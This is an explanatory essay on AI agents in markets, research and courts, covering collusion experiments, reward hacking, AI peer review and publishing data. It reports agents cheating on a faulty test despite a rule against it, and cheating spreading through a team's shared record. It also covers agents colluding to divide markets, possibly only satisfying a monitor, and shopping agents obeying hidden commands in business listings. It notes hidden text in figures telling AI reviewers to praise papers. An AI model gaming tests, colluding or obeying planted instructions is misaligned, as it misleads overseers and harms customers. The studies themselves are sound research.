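Similar behaviour in a financial market could make prices less informative. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. The traders used Q-learning in an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading model, according to slides discussing the paper (Yang, 2025). Such traders have to trade carefully, because a large order moves the price and reveals what they know. In the simulation,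 they earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues found two separate causes. The first resembles the threat of a price war. If the price suggests that somebody has traded too aggressively, the others trade aggressively too, and everyone earns less for a while. This works only when random trading is low enough for the price to be a useful sign of aggressive trading, and when many investors pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

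The second cause is a flaw in how the programs learn. A program might place a large order that would be profitable on average but loses money because of bad luck. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it never discovers the mistake. If all the programs learn in the same way, they may all become too cautious. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the harm to both artificial intelligence and stupidity, and note that prices can carry less information and trading can become more difficult. Preventing the programs from detecting and punishing one another would not fix this flaw.

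In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. This is a fair objection to blaming anyone, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "collusion" partly because of its legal meaning. But other investors rely on prices to reflect what informed traders know, so they lose information whatever the cause. A larger limitation is that simple Q-learning programs may behave quite differently from the systems trading firms use. Firms could also notice that their programs had become too cautious and make them experiment again.

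### Fines for dividing a market

Agents that learn from profits to keep prices high might also learn from fines to stop. *Institutional AI*, the proposal described earlier for governing agents through explicit rules and sanctions, has an experimental companion. The experiment uses a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With two firms and two products, each firm can concentrate on one product and leave the other to its rival. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already found that language models divide a market this way without being told to and without communicating directly.

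The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against itself and against each of the others. It ran 90 times under each of three sets of rules. In the first, the agents simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion and market division, and warned that they might be monitored. In the third, an automatic monitor tracked what the firms produced, warned any that appeared to be dividing the market, and fined them if they continued. The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Firms that kept offending could be suspended, while those that changed course could earn reduced penalties. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

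The researchers classified market division as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than 150% above its level under independent competition. Severe division occurred in 45 of the 90 runs without rules, 40 of those with only the written prohibition, and 5 of those with monitoring and fines. The fines reduced market division for every model and pair. The prohibition alone had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more under it.

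The threat of fines alone was not enough. The monitor issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times, and only 9 of the 90 runs needed no enforcement. With an average of almost five fines per run, the scheme mostly corrected the agents after they had started to divide the market. This would be harder in a real market, where a regulator might need years to build a case. In the experiment, the monitor saw every firm's output immediately, and no firm could escape a penalty by changing its name.

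The measured fall in collusion also may not mean that the agents competed much harder. The monitor acted on specialisation and market concentration, which were also the main measures of success, and the notices included advice to diversify, so the agents might only have learned to meet the monitor's criteria. Profits fell by about 16% compared with the runs without rules, but the fines account for some of that, so the fall does not show how much customers gained. The main comparison also cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of repeated, specific advice. A fourth group with the same notices but no fines would have helped to separate them.

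The written prohibition failed, whereas Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. This may be because an agent that sets a single price can obey by lowering it, while an agent that makes two products may not recognise that specialising in the cheaper one breaks the rule. Even if instructions work, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to give them, and Keppo and colleagues think checking whether firms had done so would be impractical for now.

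### Do buyers' agents reward quality?

Competition also depends on buyers choosing well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated marketplace, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' usual price to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the items usually cost $20, a suitable order at $18 leaves the customer $22 better off, while an unsuitable one at $15 leaves the customer $15 worse off.

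When the researchers gave each buyer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes regardless of the other requirements. These agents could therefore respond to quality to some extent, especially when they were given good candidates.

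In a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many results they saw. Gemini contacted more as the list grew, but its choices did not improve.

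Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they accepted it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. These percentages do not measure how much customers lost, because taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But Bansal and colleagues suggest that this habit may help explain why longer lists led to worse purchases, since an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses may get a poor offer first. If buyers behave this way, a business may gain more from answering quickly than from improving what it sells.

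Some agents were also easy to deceive. Businesses tried fake awards, invented reviews, and hidden commands in their descriptions that told agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. Hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and differed greatly from one another, so these results are a poor guide to how newer agents would behave.

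In the marketplace, a restaurant that disappointed a customer did not lose later business, and neither side learned from earlier purchases. The experiment therefore tests how well buyers observe and compare, but not whether their choices lead sellers to improve. Over several rounds, reviews might correct the preference for speed, or dishonest businesses might learn to manipulate the reviews as well.

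### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents that work in teams can also respond to what their colleagues do and what happens to them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents copy reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Its 17 experiments tested 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

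Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code specifically to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read their colleagues' submissions from the previous round. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

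Even when the record was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to follow, 33% of team members cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team members with an empty record, only 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and did not cancel the rule against cheating, but many agents seem to have treated it as permission to cheat.

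Models differed greatly in how often they cheated. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Agents were less likely to copy a cheat when the record marked it as rejected, but many still did. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. It is hard to tell how many of these 59 were influenced by the cheat they saw, because the cheating rate among agents who had seen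 no cheat varied so much with their instructions.

Others can learn from a visible refusal that the institution disapproves of something, but they may also learn how to do it. The agents in these experiments had been unable to pass the faulty test honestly, and the record contained code that passed. This matters most for institutions that leave rejected work in public view, such as software projects with open records of refused code. Journals usually keep rejected papers private, so their refusals reveal less. A court may need to describe misconduct in detail so that others understand the ruling, but it could leave out instructions that would make the misconduct easy to repeat.

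The experiments probably make refusal look weaker than it would be in a working court or journal. Correct code could not pass the visible tests, so the automatic system rejected honest work as well as the cheating it was set to reject. A refusal therefore gave agents little reason to prefer honesty. When six honest colleagues had all failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Agents also faced no penalty for copying a rejected cheat, whereas agents in the Cournot market lost their own profits. The results apply best to institutions whose refusals carry no further penalty and whose standards good work often fails to meet.

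Warnings from honest colleagues were more effective, but only if they came early. When one agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of the agents that had seen an unmarked cheat copied it. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% copied it despite the same warning. An institution that accepts work first and investigates complaints later could therefore struggle to undo a mistake.

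Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread through a network.

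Seeing an accepted cheat had much less effect on later work when a new agent took over. When the same agent continued to a second problem, it cheated 70% of the time if it had seen an accepted cheat during the first, and 32% if its first record had been empty. When a new agent took on the second problem with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing an agent may therefore remove much of the influence of bad examples, as long as the replacement does not read the same record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.

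## Experiments with AI as reviewer and judge

Hidden tests suit software because someone can specify in advance what a correct program should do. Nobody can do that for most papers or lawsuits, so people have to check them by reading, which limits how many they can check. AI could remove this limit if it judged well enough.

How well an AI judges depends on the question. There is usually an answer to whether a paper's results follow from its data, but experts disagree more about whether the paper is significant. Bichler and Gopal cite a pilot project that scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, and found reviewers more consistent about quality. Legal decisions differ from paper reviews because a judge applies rules to people whose circumstances the rules may not fit.

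### Advice to human reviewers

The largest trial used AI only as an adviser. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They divided the papers at random into three equal groups and offered AI feedback on none of the reviews in the first group, half in the second and all in the third. An hour after a reviewer posted a review, a chain of language models checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then sent suggestions that the reviewer could ignore. This took about a minute and cost 50 cents per review.

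Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, although the sample came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with reviews selected for feedback and 30.8% for other papers, a difference that could be due to chance.

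The feedback made reviews clearer, but the trial provides little evidence about whether the conference chose better papers, since acceptance rates could be similar even if different papers were accepted. People still did all the reading, and they had slightly more to read because authors' replies grew by 6%. The software rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers required a direct quotation from the paper as proof, so it mostly helped reviewers improve their writing.

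### AI reviews compared with human ones

Many people like reviews written entirely by AI. The organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people surveyed there preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising new points. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. In an older survey that Thakkar and colleagues cite, 82.4% of 308 researchers found GPT-4's feedback more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. This is an easy standard to meet, because the feedback only had to be more useful than that of some reviewers, not the typical one. Both surveys also measured opinions of the reviews rather than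 their accuracy.

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI should not yet write reviews. They had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The agents used software that Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, an account of the first conference with AI agents as both main authors and reviewers. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews, on a measure where 1 means practically the same content. The agents also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in under 1%. A second review that repeats the first adds little, although two careful reviewers should both notice a serious error.

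The AI agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Baumann and colleagues also examined 8,015 papers that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detector labelled as AI-written. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time. The people who made these decisions could see the same reviews, so the figures reflect the reviews' influence as well as their accuracy. Human decisions are also an unreliable standard. An experiment at the NeurIPS conference suggested that about half of its accepted papers would have been rejected if different reviewers had assessed them.

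More worryingly, rewriting a paper can raise its score from an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked for a new version without new experiments. Across several models and instructions, the AI score rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most changes were stylistic, and the more substantive ones were mostly interpretations that the experiments did not support.

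People also reward polished writing. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists gave working papers higher ratings after language editing. Baumann and colleagues compared only AI scores before and after, so human reviewers might also have raised their scores. But an author cannot test a draft on the actual human referees before submitting it.

### Reading a paper and running its code

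*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment that most clearly shows the difference between judging a text and testing its claims. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Agents in one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

The journal's referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. A referee that flagged two-thirds of all drafts at random would have done about as well. All 21 text-only judging set-ups also failed a separate, simple test that used text with scrambled words.

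Agents reviewed much better when they had the code. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a gap in each between what the code did and what the paper claimed. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submissions' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. The referees' judgments of severity were therefore somewhat informative, but only a test could show which major criticisms would overturn a conclusion. Missing evidence also limited Kumar and colleagues' judges, which did much better when they could see the source article.

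Reproducing a paper's numbers does not show that its conclusions are right. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI reviewer re-ran five drafts by research agents and reproduced their numbers, yet recommended major revision for four. In one draft, meaningless substitute data had produced changes as large as the real data did, but the abstract still presented the result as an effect. The reviewer caught this, but the faults it found do not indicate how many it missed. Other automated reviewers have missed serious faults. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 37 AI-produced manuscripts passed automated review, and people then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

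### Judging what matters

No script can measure the importance of a research idea, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the raters felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

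Other researchers would agree with the preferred choice on an estimated 77% of these pairs of proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of them, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it did much worse on the rest.

The figure for agreement among researchers depends heavily on the discussion and on removing doubtful cases. Before the discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had done little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might improve the judgments of both. Even perfect agreement between a model and current researchers would show only that the model shares their opinions,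 not that it can tell which projects will succeed.

The 936 agents also seemed weaker on significance in their own research. Maier reports a comparison of 125 of their studies with 166 human papers, all on continual learning, which concerns how models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, benchmark or other concept, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, where novelty helps a paper get in.

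In another comparison, against 202 ordinary human preprints, the agents scored two points higher out of ten on rigour and 0.4 lower on novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory. The raters were two AI models that read only the text, and judges of this kind had done badly elsewhere in the experiment.

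### Rules and sympathy in court

In experiments with judges, using an invented case can make it clearer what the law requires. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied independently in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like a human judge, but this did not work.

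Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party this time, so it is less certain that sympathy sways judges than the first experiment suggested. The models tended to follow the rules in both experiments.

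Applying rules strictly could be an advantage in a court with thousands of routine claims, where similar cases should have similar outcomes. The advantage is less clear where the law leaves room for mercy or for facts that its drafters did not foresee. A judge who departs from the expected answer may be making a mistake or using discretion well, and these experiments cannot show which. They also gave the model a fixed case file, whereas lawyers in a real court would soon learn which arguments and phrases the software favoured, as Baumann and colleagues' rewriting model did with papers.

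### Repeated tries

A check that is usually right can still fail against people who keep trying. Suppose its false positive rate is 10%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If a check has a 10% false positive rate and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 41% over five attempts and 88% over 20. To keep that chance to 10% over 20 attempts, the check would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

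Human review has the same weakness, because authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal, but each attempt may take months. Twenty new versions would cost five dollars at the price of Baumann and colleagues' rewrites. If authors can run the journal's AI reviewer themselves, they can test each version privately and submit only the one that passes.

An AI reviewer that always notices a particular flaw will notice it however often the paper is resubmitted, so real attempts are not fully independent. Resubmitting helps an author most when the verdict varies between runs or depends on wording. A journal can limit this by counting attempts, keeping its reviewer private and accepting only one version of each paper. These measures work less well if the journal uses a model that anyone can buy, since authors can then practise on a very similar reviewer.

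### Shared errors

Suppose 100 journals use 100 different reviewers, each of which overlooks a different tenth of all flaws. A flawed paper that gets past one journal would probably fail at the next. If all 100 journals use the same reviewer, they all miss the same tenth of flaws. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but an author who learns which flaws the shared reviewer overlooks can exploit that at every journal.

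Baumann and colleagues prefer flawed human reviewers to flawed AI mainly because people's biases partly cancel out when an editor combines several reports, while similarly trained models may share theirs. Some authors already seem to be exploiting weaknesses that AI reviewers share. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, notes that a researcher found hidden text in published figures instructing AI reviewers to give a good assessment.

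Shared taste could also narrow what people study. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 choices between possible next steps for recent machine-learning research. The models shared some preferences that differed from those of the papers' authors, and often leaned towards scaling up or generalising existing work. That preference may be reasonable in one reviewer, but if reviewers at every journal shared it, the field would neglect other work.

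*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2026) proposes that journals openly use AI as a first reviewer. The AI would assess every submission against criteria the journal chose, but would not recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors could then withdraw the paper or contest mistakes in a short reply, though not through a formal appeal. Human reviewers would read the paper, the AI report and any reply, and people would make the decision.

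Their model shows how a shared report can both help and harm. If each of m reviewers gives the AI's estimate of quality a weight w and their own a weight 1 − w, the variance of the error in the average report is

w²A + (1 − w)²H/m,

where A is the variance of the AI's error and H that of one reviewer's own error. More reviewers shrink the second term, but no number of them can shrink the first, because they have all read the same report.

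In one example, three unaided reviewers produce an error variance of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer, gives the time saved to the other two, and shows them a report from an AI that is less accurate than any of them. With a 20% weight on the AI, the error variance falls to 0.463. Bhargava and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the extra time per reviewer. But by the same formula, keeping all three reviewers at their original hours and showing them the AI report would reduce the error variance to 0.385. The benefit in this example comes from the extra opinion, and dropping a reviewer cancels most of it.

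The benefit also depends on how much weight reviewers give the AI. Two reviewers using the AI beat three unaided reviewers only if that weight is between about 15% and 31%. At 50%, the variance rises to 0.65. The model also assumes that the AI's errors are unbiased and unrelated to the reviewers' own, but rewriting a paper to please the AI biases the AI's assessment upwards. Bhargava and colleagues suggest withholding the AI report from some reviewers at random, which would let a journal measure how much the others rely on it. Many reviewers already consult AI privately, and a journal cannot measure that influence.

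MoltJournal, Törnberg's journal for research agents, tries to make errors less uniform by drawing reviewers from different model families where possible. This may not be enough, since Baumann and colleagues' rewrites raised scores from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Torres, agents earn the right to publish in MoltJournal only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate, and anyone can download the record of submissions, reviews and decisions. If a submission requires three credits and a review earns one, for example, agents must write three reviews for each paper they submit. The number of reviews then keeps up with the number of papers, but Törnberg warns that credits could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests having the reviews reviewed too.

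### Checks that scale with computing power

Repeated attempts are harmless when a check is mechanical and practically never passes unsound work. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Even if the checker wrongly passed one bad proof in a billion, a million bad attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of getting one through. An AI system can therefore generate and check as many candidates as its computing power allows, and keep whatever passes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) credits this approach with improving bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

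A machine-checked proof still leaves some work for people. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, written entirely in Lean. Lean's checker established that the proof was correct, but Torres reports that nobody yet understood it, and three mathematicians proposed a joint project to extract a version that people could read.

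Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In the same month, OpenAI published a proof of how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Its Lean version covers only methods that do not use division, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. Comparing two statements is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both.

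Few disputes in courts or journals can be settled entirely by a mechanical check, though many have parts that can. Baumann and colleagues see a role for AI in finding invented references, because a person can quickly confirm the result. They are more cautious about tools for finding scientific errors, where false alarm rates can reach 35%. Zitnik points out that each test in biomedicine is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. An AI reviewer could recalculate a drug trial's statistics in minutes, but finding out whether the drug works in other patients would take another trial.

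## Records from scientific publishing

Publishers' records cover far more papers than any experiment with AI reviewers. But nobody randomly assigned authors to use AI or not, so it is harder to tell what caused the changes these records show.

### Submissions and reviewers

According to publishers' figures that Achim collects, Elsevier received 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. Over much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by about 4–6% a year. The comparison is rough, because a paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts counts as four submissions but one publication. Some of the recent growth could come from authors sending the same papers to more journals.

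This matters less for arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It received 284,486 submissions in 2025, 14.3% more than in 2024, and growth has since been much faster. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, gives totals of 9,869 for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026, so monthly submissions doubled in eight years and then doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

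Reviewers have become harder to recruit. Achim cites data from a major submission system, where people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. At those rates, an editor who wanted two reviews would have had to send about five invitations in 2018 and nine in 2024. However, the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, which would offset the lower acceptance rate, so these figures do not show that people were reviewing less in total.

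Most of this decline cannot be due to generative AI, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already fallen from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Journals were already short of willing reviewers when AI began adding papers.

### Authors who adopted AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which mostly covers social science and law. To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the word choice changed. If a later abstract resembled the rewrites closely enough, they treated its author as an AI user from then on. They then compared the change in that author's output with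 the change for similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. They left out the core AI fields, where research was growing quickly anyway.

After researchers adopted AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. Gains by group ranged from 24% on arXiv, for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89% on bioRxiv, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern is consistent with AI helping most with writing in a second language.

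Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole rise. The detector can only find people who post papers, and it has more chances to wrongly flag those who post more. If it mistook 5% of human-written abstracts for AI, an author with ten papers would have a 40% chance of looking like an AI user, compared with 10% for an author with two. Comparing similar authors removes some of this bias, but the detector would still be more likely to flag someone who was starting to publish more. On the other hand, it misses people who heavily edit AI-written text, so the comparison group probably contains some AI users, which would make the measured gain too small.

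The study also tested whether complex writing still goes with good research. It measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and counted a paper as successful if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

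Signalling theory predicts that a signal loses its value once anyone can send it, but not that it will come to indicate the opposite. Complex prose in AI-assisted papers may partly reflect how much of the writing the author left to the model, and authors with weak results may leave more. The finding is also mildly reassuring about peer review, because success here meant the approval of reviewers, who cannot simply have been taking complicated prose as a sign of merit.

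### One journal's submissions

As the AI task force of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues had access to records that outsiders rarely see. For *More Versus Better* (2026), they examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract and review with Pangram, a commercial detector, on a scale from fully human to fully AI-written. Almost everything from before ChatGPT's release scored as human, which suggests that the detector rarely misclassified human-written abstracts and reviews at this journal.

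Submissions were 42% higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes the first year of ChatGPT, so if AI was already adding submissions in 2023, the 42% understates its effect. By February 2026, most submissions showed some use of AI in the writing.

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the growth to AI, because the number of papers with little or no AI writing fell while the number with more of it rose. This is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if submissions had grown for some other reason while existing authors switched to AI. A comparison of business schools is more persuasive. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including this one, and some schools responded by publishing more in them. After ChatGPT's release, these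 schools increased their submissions more than schools with similar earlier publication records did, by about 0.1 papers per school per month. The extra papers all came from the categories with more AI writing. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is statistically weaker.

The journal's editors turned away most of the papers with a lot of AI writing:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
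|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column somewhat understates how well the heavily AI-written papers did. Of the 144 that went to reviewers, 46 had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, presumably because many were recent and still under review. If these 46 do as well as the other 98, the share invited to revise will be closer to 5%.

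The prose also became harder to read, with the average readability score falling by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Heavily AI-written papers scored worst. Gartenberg and colleagues treat this as a fall in writing quality, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the same formula to measure the complexity of the writing, which used to accompany good research. Both studies measured the soundness of the research only through the judgments of editors and reviewers.

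Those verdicts do suggest that something besides style was wrong, because papers with high AI scores were rejected more often even when they were as readable as others. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the difference in editorial decisions between high and low AI use was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI users may therefore mostly be authors whose papers editors would have rejected anyway. Nobody assessed the rejected papers independently, so it is also unclear how many good papers the editors turned away.

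The journal coped by increasing its deputy editors, who make the first decision, from six to 11, and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. This kept the average load roughly steady for deputy editors and reviewers and sometimes reduced it for senior editors, although some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Gartenberg and colleagues do not report how long authors waited.

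Rejection does not seem to have discouraged these submissions so far, since the number scoring above 70% kept rising. An author whose university counts papers may find a 3–5% chance worth taking if the manuscript took only days to write. Authors can also send rejected papers to other journals. Of the rejected papers scoring above 70%, 1.9% had appeared in a journal, though none in a selective one, compared with 0.8% of those scoring under 15%. This difference may mean little, because the 1.9% is only about eight papers and most rejected manuscripts could not be traced.

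### AI-written reviews

More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* also show some use of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper while allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were much harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. AI writing had no detectable effect on editors' decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that fully AI-written reviews raise the chance of rejection by as much as 15 percentage points or lower it by as much as nine.

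For ICLR 2026, Naito cites an estimate, reported in *Nature*, that AI had written 21% of the reviews in full. Nobody watched the reviewers at work, so a figure like this depends on software that classifies text. If the software flags a share q of all reviews, wrongly flags a share f of human ones and misses a share m of AI ones, the true share is

(q − f)/(1 − f − m).

In an independent test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. At those error rates, if it flagged 21% of reviews, the true share of AI reviews would be 21–22%. A detector that missed nothing but wrongly flagged 10% of human reviews would also flag 21% if the true share were 12%. Naito cites a study in which widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers.

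Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a model wrote the text of a review. One reviewer might read a paper closely, note its faults and ask a model to turn the notes into a report. Another might upload the paper without reading it and ask a model to write the review. The detector could label both reviews as fully AI-written, although only the first reviewer assessed the paper.

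### Invented references

Invented references should be easier to confirm, because the cited work either exists or does not. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) analysed every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of these were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. Using automatic and manual checks, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found invented references in 2.3% of papers at a 2026 conference on computing education. According to figures cited by Naito, about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented.

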